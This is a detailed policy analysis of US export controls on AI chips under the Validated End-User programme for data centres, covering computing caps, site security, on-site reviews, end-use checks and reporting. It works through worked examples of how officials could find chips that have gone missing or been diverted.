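*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a bulletin for users of the government's export filing system, describes Universal VEU status as a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, except in Macau and the D:5 countries. National VEU status covered one country, and its holders could receive chips only up to a cumulative TPP allocation. Applicants for either status had to own their computing capacity. This mattered because different companies may own a data centre's building, own its servers and run its service. An owner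 that could not vouch for all the required information had to name the other companies involved in running the site.

**Computing caps.** In Supplement No. 10 to part 748, BIS limited where a Universal VEU could put its chips. Each limit was a share of the total TPP of the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. The company could put no more than 25% of that total in countries outside a list of close allies, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. A company headquartered in the United States could put no more than 50% of its total outside the United States.

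A company with 400,000 identical chips could put up to 100,000 of them outside the listed countries, with at most 28,000 in any one country. Three countries could hold at most 84,000, so the company would need a fourth to use its full allowance.

Because the caps were percentages of the company's total, they rose and fell with it. If the company bought another 100,000 chips for its home market, its limit in each unlisted country would rise from 28,000 to 35,000. If it instead retired 100,000 chips at home, the limit would fall to 21,000, and a country where it already had 25,000 chips would be over the limit. The caps applied to transfers and installations, so the company would probably not have had to remove chips there, but it could not have added any.

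The caps governed where chips were located but did not limit who could use them remotely. They would mainly have kept most large AI capacity in the United States and allied countries. BIS also required Universal VEUs to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the authorisation or building in a new country, so officials could object or add conditions first.

A VEU, its parents and its subsidiaries could have no ties, including joint activities and research agreements, to military-intelligence end users or to "military end users" as defined in the EAR. BIS thus made clear that it would judge data centres by the conduct of their corporate group as well as their own, a question raised by the first five approvals in China. Hua Hong NEC would probably have failed this test because its parent group made military electronics.

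BIS also assessed foreign influence using criteria from the rules for US contractors that handle classified information. A VEU had to report shares held by companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, and loans from such companies. For companies listed on an allied stock exchange, BIS exempted holdings under 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a company worth $100 billion, $1 million is 0.001% of the shares, and the company might have no way of knowing who held so small a stake.

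**Physical, technical and staff security.** The main requirements were:

- Server areas could have no windows, and each site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time.
- Each site had to meet the controls in NIST's publication 800-53 at the level of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year.
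- The operator had to detect tampering with the hardware and have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips.
- People with unescorted access needed vetting. The operator was to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, or for a party on a US sanctions list.
- People who had worked for other companies based in those places needed extra checks on their continuing ties.
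- The operator had to track chips in transit, check them on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. It also needed a verifiable way to dispose of old chips.

An outside assessor could test most of these requirements, because they resembled what US agencies already demanded of their own suppliers. The seizure requirement was an exception, because an operator can plan for theft but can hardly prevent its host government from taking the chips by force. BIS relied partly on governments to prevent seizure, since a National VEU needed an arrangement between its government and the United States.

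Some requirements protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. For the most advanced closed models, the operator had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how quickly data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, well-defined set of functions, such as answering users' questions.

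Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the dividing line is about 63 kilobytes a second, only about one and a half times the rate of a high-quality music stream. Almost any useful interface to such a model would have needed the stricter treatment.

Operators needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the listed allied countries, or to rent out machines to a company based outside those countries to train such models. They could fine-tune an existing model without permission if that took no more than 25% of the computing operations used in the original training. Customers could also run finished models freely. To apply these limits, an operator needed to know whether a customer was training or running a model, and roughly how large the job was.

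BIS did not require an outside certificate for the operator's knowledge of its customers. The operator had to check them itself and tell BIS if it failed to meet a requirement. The requirements that protected the site from intruders were therefore the strictest and easiest to verify, while those addressing the risk from paying customers relied more on the operator's word.

### Finding 2,000 chips with no stated use

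This example shows how an official might check a compute budget, using invented figures for the site and its customers. An applicant wants 10,000 chips for one data centre, each equivalent to an H100 (TPP 15,840). The applicant's control plan assigns them as follows.

| Stated use | Chips | TPP (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training the operator's own models | 3,000 | 47.5 |
| Fraud detection for a named bank | 1,500 | 23.8 |
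| Research by a group of universities | 1,000 | 15.8 |
| Small cloud customers | 2,000 | 31.7 |
| Spares and maintenance | 500 | 7.9 |
| **Total with a stated use** | **8,000** | **126.7** |
| **Total requested** | **10,000** | **158.4** |
| **No stated use** | **2,000** | **31.7** |

The stated uses account for 8,000 chips, so 2,000 have no stated use. Those 2,000 chips could provide more than 30 million TPP of remote computing. Suppliers to a data centre now need a licence if the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to a company from Macau or a D:5 country.

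The applicant may have an innocent reason for requesting more chips than its customers need, such as expecting to sign another customer or wanting a reserve in case part of the site fails. The roadmap helps officials judge that explanation. If the applicant plans to install the last 2,000 of its 10,000 chips in its second year, its lack of customers for them is not surprising. If all 10,000 are to arrive at opening, the applicant is spending $60 million, at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, on chips it has no plan to use. The committee could ask for a better explanation, or approve the site on condition that it receive no more than 8,000 chips until the applicant names a use for the rest.

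Officials should also test the stated uses. Suppose the bank processes 50 million transactions a day, or about 580 a second, with peaks of ten times that rate. If one chip can check 100 transactions a second, the bank needs about 58 chips, but the plan gives it 1,500. The bank may also train its own models, which would need far more computing power, but the applicant has not said so. This use has a named customer and a plausible purpose, but most of its chips are as unexplained as the missing 2,000.

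The small cloud customers together have as much computing power as the chips with no stated use. They may change every month, so the operator cannot name them all in advance, and officials have to rely on how it checks new customers, including whether it would notice that twenty small accounts belonged to one company.

An applicant could hide a surplus by raising every stated use by 25%, so that training took 3,750 chips, the bank 1,875, and so on. The total would then be exactly 10,000, leaving no gap in the table. To find the surplus, officials would need evidence of demand, such as signed contracts, the size of planned training runs, or the customers' own estimates.

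### Why a plan needs logs or a visit

A control plan describes what an operator intends to do. If a data centre has not opened, the plan may be all that officials can examine. Even in January 2025, BIS accepted "a credible plan" as an alternative to a track record on security. Once the site is running, officials can compare the plan with what the operator does.

The logs usually provide the best evidence. From January to June, a chip is available for 181 days, or 4,344 hours, so the 10,000 chips in the example provide about 43.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the logs show that 30 million of these went to customers and the operator's own work, and that chips were idle or under repair for another 6 million. That leaves about 7.4 million chip-hours unaccounted for, equivalent to roughly 1,700 chips running all the time. Officials can then ask for the site's electricity records. At 700 watts each,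 1,700 busy chips draw about 1.2 megawatts, while idle chips draw much less, so the records would help show whether the missing hours were idle time or unrecorded work.

The scheduled reports contained less detail than this. In October 2024 BIS asked data centres to describe how they were using their computing power and to list their customers and each one's use of it. It did not ask for the logs, although it could review the operator's records, on site if necessary. An operator could therefore send a description that repeated its control plan, and officials would not discover that actual use differed until they asked for the records.

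Even complete logs can mislead, because they identify accounts and not who is using them. Suppose the plan gives 500 chips to a reseller in Singapore, and the logs show the reseller using 500 chips. A Chinese company could still be renting all 500 from the reseller. To discover that, officials would need the reseller's customer records, which the data centre may never have seen. An outside assessor who certified the site's cybersecurity would probably miss it too, since every password and access control would be working as designed.

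The operator also controls its own logs. Honest staff may find traces left by an outsider who breaks in, but a dishonest operator can write a good plan, run prohibited work and delete the records. Officials at the site have a better chance of catching this. They can choose a rack of servers and a date, then ask an administrator to show who was using the rack that day, which gives the operator much less time to prepare an answer than a twice-yearly report does.

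## On-site reviews before and after approval

Under 15 CFR 748.15, US officials may visit a company before the End-User Review Committee (ERC) approves it, and again afterwards. BIS also makes well over a thousand ordinary checks a year on foreign companies without this approval. Those checks are the best public evidence of how much a visit can find.

### A visit before approval and visits after it

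One factor the committee considers is "the need for an on-site review prior to approval". The committee may request a visit, but BIS has not specified in the regulation what the visitors should examine. The first five companies in China got their status without a visit.

Officials would learn most from a visit before approval when the applicant is a newcomer. They could see whether the building exists, whether it has enough power and cooling for the chips requested, and whether the applicant runs the site. They would learn much less about the customers, who may not have signed contracts yet if the data centre is new.

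After approval, two separate provisions allow US officials to make on-site checks. Under paragraph (f)(2), BIS periodically reviews the certificates, shipment records and scheduled reports of exporters, reexporters and validated end-users, all of whom must let it inspect these records on site if it asks. BIS also requires the end-user to agree, in a signed statement submitted with its application, to accept visits by US officials to verify that it is meeting the conditions of its approval.

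A company's records don't cover everything it promises. If a factory's approval letter forbids it to make chips with features below a certain size, purchase records will show that the equipment arrived, but officials have to look at production to find out what the factory makes with it.

This difference became more important for data centres in January 2025, when BIS reduced the operator's scheduled report to an inventory, the dates of receipt and, for National VEUs only, a list of customers. An official relying on paragraph (f)(2) alone could have asked a Universal VEU for the inventory but probably not for a customer list. To see a customer list, the official would have needed the company's wider promise and a relevant condition in its approval letter.

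BIS originally wrote these review provisions for factories, and its earlier text, which covered only China and India, has nearly the same wording. When the agency added data centres, it extended the records duty to people who make in-country transfers but otherwise changed the reviews little. It set no minimum number of visits and no notice period. If BIS later drops the licence requirement for an item, it can still review the records of earlier shipments.

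### Ordinary end-use checks

BIS calls its visits to other foreign companies end-use checks. It makes a pre-licence check while an application is pending, to establish that the parties are genuine and the stated use is credible, and a post-shipment verification after delivery. Diaz Trade Law, a firm that advises exporters, notes that BIS may verify a shipment even if it needed no licence. A German university that needed no licence to buy AI servers could therefore still receive a visit.

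BIS specialists choose cases by searching shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments. BIS export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates make most of the visits. The company normally gets a letter from the embassy or consulate that names the transactions and asks it to arrange a date, although in some countries the host government contacts the company instead.

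At the site, the officer wants to meet someone who understands the whole business and someone who knows the transactions in the letter. The officer asks for air waybills, invoices and customs declarations, and then for the item itself or evidence of what happened to it. Section 762.7(b) of the EAR already requires a foreign recipient to let an authorised BIS official inspect and copy the records it must keep, so a validated end-user's promise mainly adds advance consent to visits and approval conditions for the visitors to check.

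BIS gives each check one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the company is using the item as the rules and any licence require. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a breach, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or could not be found.

An incomplete check can lead to restrictions on a company without any proof of wrongdoing. *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows BIS to put a company on its Unverified List if the company cannot show what happened to the goods, if officials cannot confirm that it exists, or if the host government does not cooperate. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company. For shipments that need no licence, they must first obtain a signed statement in which the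 company agrees, among other things, to cooperate with checks on any transaction from the past five years.

Under a policy in place since October 2022, if the host government prevents a check from being completed within 60 days of BIS listing the company, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the Entity List, according to Diaz Trade Law. Most of the companies affected have been in China.

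| Visit | Timing | Main question | If the visit cannot take place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before approval | While the ERC considers the application | Do the company and site match the application? | The ERC can refuse approval |
| Review after approval | At any time | Is the company meeting its conditions and keeping its records? | The ERC can remove the company |
| Pre-licence check | Before a licensed shipment | Are the parties and the stated use genuine? | BIS can list the company as unverified |
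| Post-shipment verification | After delivery | Where is the item, and who is using it for what? | BIS can list the company as unverified |

### Why the host government decides

A US official has no legal power to enter a building in another country. Embassy staff work there with the host government's consent, which a company cannot give on its government's behalf. A 2008 Export Law Blog post questioned why BIS had expected to make official inspections abroad, given how sensitive most countries are about foreign law enforcement on their soil.

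End-use checks in China were a problem long before the VEU programme. USINFO (2002), a US government news service, reported GAO's finding that US officials there had never made an end-use check on chipmaking equipment and had 700 checks on other goods outstanding. In April 2004 the two governments reached an understanding on end-use visits that, according to USINFO (2004), set out procedures and a way of raising disputes. The understanding dealt with checks on licensed shipments, so when BIS created a programme without licences three years later, the Chinese government treated reviews under it as something new.

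The 60-day rule changed the incentives by penalising companies when their government refused checks. BIS introduced it in early October 2022, days into fiscal 2023. Post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The timing suggests that the threat of penalties worked, but the threat probably does not account for the whole rise, because China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions early in 2023.

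BIS partly avoided the problem in the data-centre branch by excluding China and allowing for assurances from host governments. If a host government later changed its mind, a National VEU there would still have been in much the same position as the Chinese factories in 2007.

### What GAO found in 2008

GAO's audit is the fullest public account of how reviews of validated end-users were supposed to work. Commerce told GAO that it had planned to review each company every six months, using public data, the company's reports, intelligence assessments and information from BIS's enforcement staff. Six months after a company's first shipment under the programme, officials would begin a second set of six-monthly reviews that also used export records from the Census Bureau and US exporters. The ERC would then decide whether the results justified a visit.

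Commerce officials said the committee might consider the volume and military usefulness of the goods, the site's location, the company's owners and its licensing history. These criteria are sensible, but in September 2008 they were still a draft that the agencies had not agreed on. There were no procedures for the visit itself. In March 2008 the export control officer in Beijing, who might have had to make the first visit, told GAO that she did not know how it would be done.

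Commerce also lacked permission to conduct the reviews. The Chinese commerce ministry told GAO that it would accept reviews under the 2004 understanding or under a new agreement written for the programme. It also asked Commerce to approve no more companies until the two sides had agreed terms. Commerce requested one review under the 2004 understanding as a stopgap. According to Commerce, Chinese officials were receptive, but the two sides postponed the visit while they negotiated. Eleven months after the first approvals, Commerce had not reported any reviews to GAO.

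The stopgap also brought back some of the paperwork that the programme was meant to remove. The 2004 understanding required an End-User Statement, a document that the buyer obtains from the Chinese government. The VEU rules did not require one, so to make its reviews possible, Commerce asked the five companies in April 2008 to obtain the statements voluntarily. One of the companies told GAO that some of its suppliers had kept using their existing licences to avoid the extra paperwork.

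Commerce rejected GAO's recommendation to suspend the programme in China. It argued that the 2004 understanding covered every export-control inspection there, that Commerce already had general procedures for end-use checks, and that it should write specific guidance for each company as needed. GAO replied that Commerce had consistently described end-use checks and on-site reviews as different activities. In an end-use check, an officer checks whether an item is being used as licensed. In an on-site review, officials might also have to verify a customer list or test whether a factory's order system can separate civilian from military buyers.

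GAO's case was stronger than Commerce's. Guidance tailored to each company is useful, but without common procedures, reviewers might audit one company and only tour another's factory. Commerce's argument about the 2004 understanding was more reasonable, since Chinese officials had offered to use it, but by September 2008 nobody had shown that it would work.

### The agreement with China in January 2009

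In December 2008, The Washington Times reported that BIS had drafted a rule to suspend the programme. BIS disputed the article, saying it had been able to make site checks in China and was only trying to formalise future procedures. The threat of suspension seems to have been real, though it may have been a negotiating tactic. *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009), an article in the trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, called the threat a "last ditch ploy" to make China accept audits.

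Officials signed an agreement in Beijing at midnight on 12 January 2009, eight days before the Obama administration took office. According to WTTL, it allowed BIS to audit the compliance records of validated end-users and interview their employees. Under the existing arrangement for post-shipment verifications, BIS could only physically inspect goods to check that they were in the right place and in approved use. The change was a substantial gain because records and interviews could reveal that a machine at its approved site was making parts for an unapproved customer.

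*BIS Announces Full Implementation of the Validated End-User Program for China* (2009) came out the next day but gave no terms, because the agreement was classified. The deal also unblocked five more applications that officials had finished reviewing. One BIS source told WTTL that the ten companies would account for about 90% of licensed exports to China, although Commerce had earlier given GAO a figure of 40%.

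The US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China* credits the agreement with reviving a programme that had nearly collapsed. BIS approved another company in China in April 2009 and the first in India that July. In a later rule, *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users*, BIS said that it would "inform" the Chinese commerce ministry if it thought a review was warranted. That wording suggests BIS would notify the ministry rather than ask its permission, but only the agreement's classified text would show whether the ministry could still refuse.

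GAO later marked both parts of its recommendation as implemented, noting that Commerce had reached the agreement and that, according to Commerce officials, reviews had begun. It did not report how many reviews took place or what they found. The public record therefore supports the claim that China agreed to reviews of validated end-users and that some took place, but it does not show how thorough they were.

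### How many visits BIS can make

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers made about 88% of them, or roughly 1,620. Of the 1,840 checks, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and only 54 were pre-licence checks, while BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025.

An officer who makes three visits a week for 45 weeks completes 135 a year, so 1,620 checks would take twelve officers. This is an estimate, and BIS may well have more officers who each make fewer visits. Either way, they are a small part of the agency, which had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO.

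The number of BIS enforcement staff working abroad is probably rising. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), BIS requested $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the 2024 figure, and called end-use checks a critical part of that work. BIS reported a large increase in enforcement staff during 2026 but did not say how many of the new staff would work abroad.

A useful review of a data centre takes longer than an ordinary check. Suppose it takes two officers three days, including travel, for a total of six officer-days. Twelve officers who each work 225 days a year have 2,700 officer-days between them.

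| Sites reviewed once a year | Officer-days needed | Share of twelve officers' time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 60 | 2% |
| 100 | 600 | 22% |
| 450 | 2,700 | 100% |

BIS expected about ten applications for the data-centre branch. Even if each applicant had several sites, a dozen officers could have visited them all every year and still done most of their other work. They could not do the same for every foreign site with advanced chips. BIS publishes no count of those sites, but there are probably far more than 450, since any university, bank or cloud company in an unrestricted country can own a rack of AI servers.

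A validated end-user programme gives officials a short list of large sites whose owners have agreed to visits, and a few large sites can hold more computing power than hundreds of small ones. This is a good argument for such a programme, but it only holds if officials visit the sites, and BIS never committed to a minimum number of reviews.

In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification, or about one in 10,300. This ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is, because the total appears to include all exports, most of which need no licence and raise no security concern. BIS could be verifying a much higher share of advanced chips, but the published figures do not list them separately.

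### Checking 150 chips instead of 10,000

Once officials are inside a data centre, they do not have to check every chip. If a share p of the chips is missing and officials check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 200 of a site's 10,000 chips (2%) are missing, officials who check a random sample of 150 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one missing. At five minutes a chip, the check takes twelve and a half hours, or about a day's work for two people.

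| Share of chips missing | 50 checked | 150 checked | 300 checked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, if a share p of the chips is missing, officials need to check about 3/p chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would need to check about 60 if 5% were missing, and about 3,000 if 0.1% were.

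The chance that a sample exposes missing chips depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, which helps a large operator that wants to cheat. A sample of 150 will probably expose the loss of 200 chips from a site with 10,000, but if the site has 100,000, the missing share is 0.2% and the chance falls to 26%.

Officials are less likely to detect missing chips if they check whole servers rather than single chips spread across many servers. AI chips such as the H100 usually come in servers of eight, and a thief is likely to take the whole server. Suppose that 2% of the servers are gone and officials check all 152 chips in 19 servers. This amounts to only 19 independent checks, so their chance of finding a gap is 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%. If they check one chip in each of 150 servers, the chance is again 95%.

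Reviewers should draw their sample of servers from the sellers' shipment records, then ask the operator to take them to the server with each serial number. A sample drawn from the operator's inventory would miss any server the operator left out.

A missing chip needs further investigation because it may be at the manufacturer for repair, in which case an honest operator should be able to produce the return papers for that serial number. If 150 checks find no chips missing, it is unlikely that 2% or more are gone, but a loss of 20 chips in 10,000 would usually go undetected.

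### What a count cannot show

Counting the chips shows officials only where they are on the day of the visit. The company knows about an ordinary check in advance because the embassy writes to ask it to arrange a date. Advance notice matters little for a large etching machine that takes engineers weeks to install. But an AI server weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van, so an operator with two sites could show the same servers at both if the visits were a week apart. Officials can guard against this by recording serial numbers and visiting both sites on the same day.

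Reviewers also have to check that the servers contain chips, because full and empty server cases look much the same from the aisle. An administrator can quickly have each machine display the serial numbers of its chips, but the operator controls the software that displays them. Opening a few machines is slower but more reliable.

Remote use is a more serious gap. Suppose an operator has 10,000 working chips on site and rents 2,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen through a reseller. An officer making an ordinary post-shipment verification could count every chip and find none missing. The officer might reasonably rate the site favourable, since the servers are at the stated address and doing the stated work of a commercial cloud.

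To find such a customer, officials have to examine contracts, payments and usage logs, and talk to the staff who approve accounts. Checking a larger sample of chips does not help. The 2009 agreement with China included audits of records and interviews, which made it a better model for data centres in this respect than the ordinary check. Such reviews would take longer. If examining customers doubled a review from six officer-days to twelve, a dozen officers could cover at most 225 sites a year.

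### How much visits catch

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, an American company, to China through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia. One of the three was a Super Micro co-founder and board member. BIS, whose agents jointly led the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. These are accusations in an indictment, and the defendants may dispute them.

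If a server with eight H100-class chips cost $300,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers with 67,000 chips, or roughly 1.06 billion TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a National VEU at most 633 million TPP in one country in the first quarter of 2025. One alleged scheme may therefore have moved more computing power than BIS was then prepared to let a vetted company install in one country. This estimate depends on the assumed price, and it doesn't measure total smuggling because it includes only what investigators found.

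If all the servers in a case like this had gone on to China, an officer who asked to see any one of them would have found it missing. The buyer would also have needed a site that could run 67,000 chips, which draw 47 megawatts at 700 watts each. A trading company with an office and a warehouse could not have explained how it would power them. Detection therefore depends on whether an officer visits the company at all. If there were three such companies, each with a 5% chance of a visit in any year, and the scheme lasted two years, the chance of at least one visit would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. In its summary of the case, BIS mentions its investigators but no end-use check.

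A validated end-user is less likely than an ordinary consignee to be an empty front, because it has passed a review of its owners and business. If it diverts anything, it will probably divert a small part of its stock or computing time, because it needs a working site to keep its status. Officials should therefore put more effort into sampling and record checks at validated sites. For ordinary consignees, they would gain more by improving how they choose which ones to visit.

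Visits also need timely follow-up, which BIS has not always provided. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined the 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS selected in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024, and found 99 still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. The other 76 were past BIS's deadlines for submitting results, which are ten days for a favourable result and five for any other. Half had been open for more than a year.

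Thirteen of these 76 checks had unsatisfactory results, meaning that officers had failed to complete them or had found signs of a breach. Yet BIS had not put the companies on the watch list it uses to screen later licence applications, and in five cases it had not opened a preliminary investigation that its own guidance called for. The proportion is high, but it does not show how common violations are, because BIS picks high-risk shipments to check and these were the files nobody had closed.

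The backlog built up because BIS's case system cannot send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors had to look through the files one by one. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The auditors had already found in their May 2026 audit of controls on Russia and Belarus that BIS had no detailed written procedures for end-use checks. In 2008, GAO had made a similar complaint about reviews of validated end-users. BIS accepted the recommendations in the China audit. It added each of the thirteen companies to the watch list, opened an investigation into it, or did both.

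A similar delay would probably do more harm in the VEU programme, because a validated end-user can keep receiving goods until somebody reads the inspector's report and takes it to the committee.

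## Certificates, shipment notices and scheduled reports

Between visits, BIS has to rely on documents, most of which the companies write. Under paragraphs (e) to (g) of 15 CFR 748.15, the buyer certifies how it will use the goods, and the supplier tells the buyer what it has sent under the authorisation. Both keep records, and some of the companies report to BIS on fixed dates. These duties apply under the General VEU, and applied to data centres until BIS removed that branch of the programme.

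### One certificate for each supplier

An exporter or reexporter must obtain a certificate from a validated end-user before its first shipment to that company. BIS requires the certificate to have the same contents as the signed statement in the company's application, where the company accepts the limits on use and agrees to visits. BIS and each supplier therefore have these promises in writing.

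For the exporter, the certificate is mainly evidence of what it knew. If the buyer diverts a machine, the exporter can show that the buyer had promised in writing not to. The certificate doesn't protect an exporter that knew the promise was false, and under the EAR "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.

Each supplier needs the certificate only once, and BIS sets no expiry date. A company could sign one, change owners and still receive goods under it ten years later, although it would have to tell BIS about the new owner.

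The Bureau of Industry and Security created the programme in a 2007 rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls*. The rule required an End-User Statement from the Chinese government for most licensed exports to China above $50,000, but not for VEU shipments. About 540 of the 1,078 licences approved in 2006 were above that value, according to the bureau's *Supporting Statement*, which justified the new paperwork to the White House budget office.

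### Telling the buyer which goods are covered

A chip factory may buy one etching machine under a licence and another as a validated end-user, and the two may carry different conditions. For the programme's first five years, suppliers did not have to tell the factory which authorisation they had used. In April 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring suppliers to give written notice so that buyers could tell which conditions applied to each item.

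The notice must list the shipped goods that fall under the authorisation, with their ECCNs, and state that the supplier is using VEU. Under the General VEU, a company that transfers goods to a validated end-user within the same country must also send a notice, but it does not need a certificate because paragraph (e) mentions only exporters and reexporters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed that suppliers send the notice within seven days of shipment, according to its final rule. The regulation now lets the supplier and recipient choose the timeframe if they agree on it in writing before the first shipment. One notice may cover several shipments. This suits a supplier that sends spare parts every day, but a factory that agreed to quarterly notices could use a machine for almost three months before learning the conditions attached to it.

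BIS does not receive a copy of the notice, and the regulation does not explicitly require quantities or serial numbers. A careful supplier will include both, since they are already on its invoice and packing list. Without serial numbers, the notice identifies the kind of server the buyer should have but not the specific machine.

### Records of what happened to the goods

Suppliers must keep the certificates and all other VEU records under part 762 of the EAR, generally for five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the same period for documents supporting an ordinary licence application.

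The end-user has to keep records too. In its application template, BIS lists records of the items' location, quantity, value, ECCN and disposition (for instance, whether the company installed, used up, returned or scrapped them). BIS writes that validated end-users "should" keep these records, but it also has applicants certify that they will comply with the recordkeeping requirements "described above", so a company that signs has promised to keep them.

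If BIS relaxes its controls so that an item no longer needs a licence, the conditions it attached to that item under VEU lapse, but the company remains responsible for any earlier violation. The company may therefore need old records to show that it obeyed the conditions while they applied.

### Who reports, and when

| Branch | Who reports | Due date | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General VEU | Reexporters | 15 February | The previous calendar year |
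| Data Center VEU | Reexporters and data-centre operators | 15 July | 1 January to 30 June |
| Data Center VEU | Reexporters and data-centre operators | 15 January | The second half of the previous year |

The regulation requires these reports only from reexporters, not from companies that export directly from the United States. This makes sense because US exporters already file shipment details with the government electronically. BIS's older application template, however, applies the duty to direct exporters too. The bulletin *New BIS License Types* explained that in January 2025 the filing system gained separate codes for Universal and National VEU shipments, so officials could have identified them. BIS would have no such filing for a server that a distributor sends from Taiwan to Malaysia, because it never passes through a US port.

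For each validated end-user, a reexporter must report the company's name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and ECCN of the goods. BIS's explanation of its October 2024 rule, published in the Federal Register, added a list of any intermediate consignees, such as freight forwarders and warehouses, but the regulation itself leaves them out. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) followed the explanation and said that reexporters had to include them. The list would have been useful, since goods can go missing at each stop, but a reexporter could have complied with the regulation without providing it.

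The regulation requires no scheduled reports from a factory with General VEU status, but BIS says it often makes regular reports on the use of the goods a condition of approval. The approval letters are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which factories must report or what they report.

The operator of a data centre had a duty to report under the regulation itself. In the October 2024 version, BIS asked for:

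- a record of the current inventory of items it had received under the authorisation
- the dates on which it received them, and who received them
- a description of how it was using its computing power
- a list of current customers, with a description of each one's use

BIS qualified this list with "as appropriate" and said each company's authorisation would specify what its reports had to contain, so it could have asked one operator for more detail than another.

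The first reporting period ended on 30 June and the second mistakenly began on the same day, so an operator that received 800 chips that day could have listed them as new in both reports. On 15 January 2025, BIS moved the start of the second period to 1 July and shortened the report by removing most of the questions about customers and computing use. The first reports under the October rule were due that same day, so operators can have had little or no practice with the longer report.

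Under the November 2026 rules, an exporter that ships advanced computing items without a licence to a US-headquartered company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must report the shipment, according to Morrison Foerster.

### Tracing a gap of 400 chips

These documents are most useful when officials compare them, because the supplier writes some and the buyer writes others. The basic check is simple arithmetic:

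expected inventory = opening inventory + receipts − recorded departures

Suppose a data centre with Data Center VEU status opened in January with no chips. By 30 June, its suppliers had sent notices for 10,000 chips, but its July report listed an inventory of 9,600. The October 2024 reporting requirements did not cover departures, so officials could not tell from the report alone whether the missing 400 had left legitimately.

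They would first check that both figures used the same unit, since a notice may list servers while an inventory lists chips. A gap of 400 chips equals 50 servers of eight chips each, which suggests that whole servers are missing. They could then ask the operator specific questions.

| Question | Operator's answer | Chips explained | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Had everything arrived by 30 June? | 20 servers left the supplier on 27 June and arrived on 3 July | 160 | Air waybill and delivery receipt |
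| Has the manufacturer taken any back? | Six servers are away for repair | 48 | Return papers with serial numbers |
| Are any at another approved site? | 16 servers moved in May | 128 | The other site's inventory |
| Where are the rest? | The operator does not know | 0 | Serial numbers, usage logs and access records |

The first three answers account for 336 chips, leaving 64 chips in eight servers. At the earlier assumed price of $30,000 per chip, those 64 chips cost about $1.9 million. Their combined TPP is about one million.

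Officials also need to check that the conduct described in each explanation was lawful. If the second site was not on the company's approved list, the operator has accounted for the 16 servers but also admitted a violation.

The serial numbers could narrow the search for the last eight servers. If all eight appear in the usage logs until 12 March, officials can ask who entered the server hall around that date. If none appear, they probably disappeared before installation, and officials should look at the forwarder, the warehouse and whoever signed for the delivery. The names of recipients in the October 2024 report would have helped.

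Officials working from their offices would not have had the notices unless they asked for them. They could have used US export filings for direct shipments and the reexporters' reports for the rest. The operator's report and the reexporters' reports were easy to compare because they covered the same six months and were due on the same day. Comparing reports is harder under the General VEU, because reexporters report once a year and the factory may not report at all.

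A surplus would also be worth investigating. If the inventory showed 10,240 chips, the extra 240 might have arrived under an ordinary licence, or the operator might have bought chips that someone else had diverted.

This method is good at finding theft, lost deliveries and careless records. It is much weaker against an operator that lies, because the operator has the notices and knows what total officials expect. An operator that sold 400 chips could still report the full 10,000, and officials would find no gap until they visited. The method also fails if the supplier helps the buyer, since neither set of documents is then independent.

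### What the reports left out

The October 2024 report covered customers but did not require operators to disclose who owned them. An operator could name a Singapore company and describe its use without mentioning that the company's parent was in Shenzhen. Officials could look up the owners themselves, but this would take time if the operator had several hundred customers.

Resellers were a larger gap, because an operator that rented chips to a reseller with 300 clients could truthfully report one customer. In November 2026, BIS addressed this more directly with a control that covers computing power supplied through an intermediary, and exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

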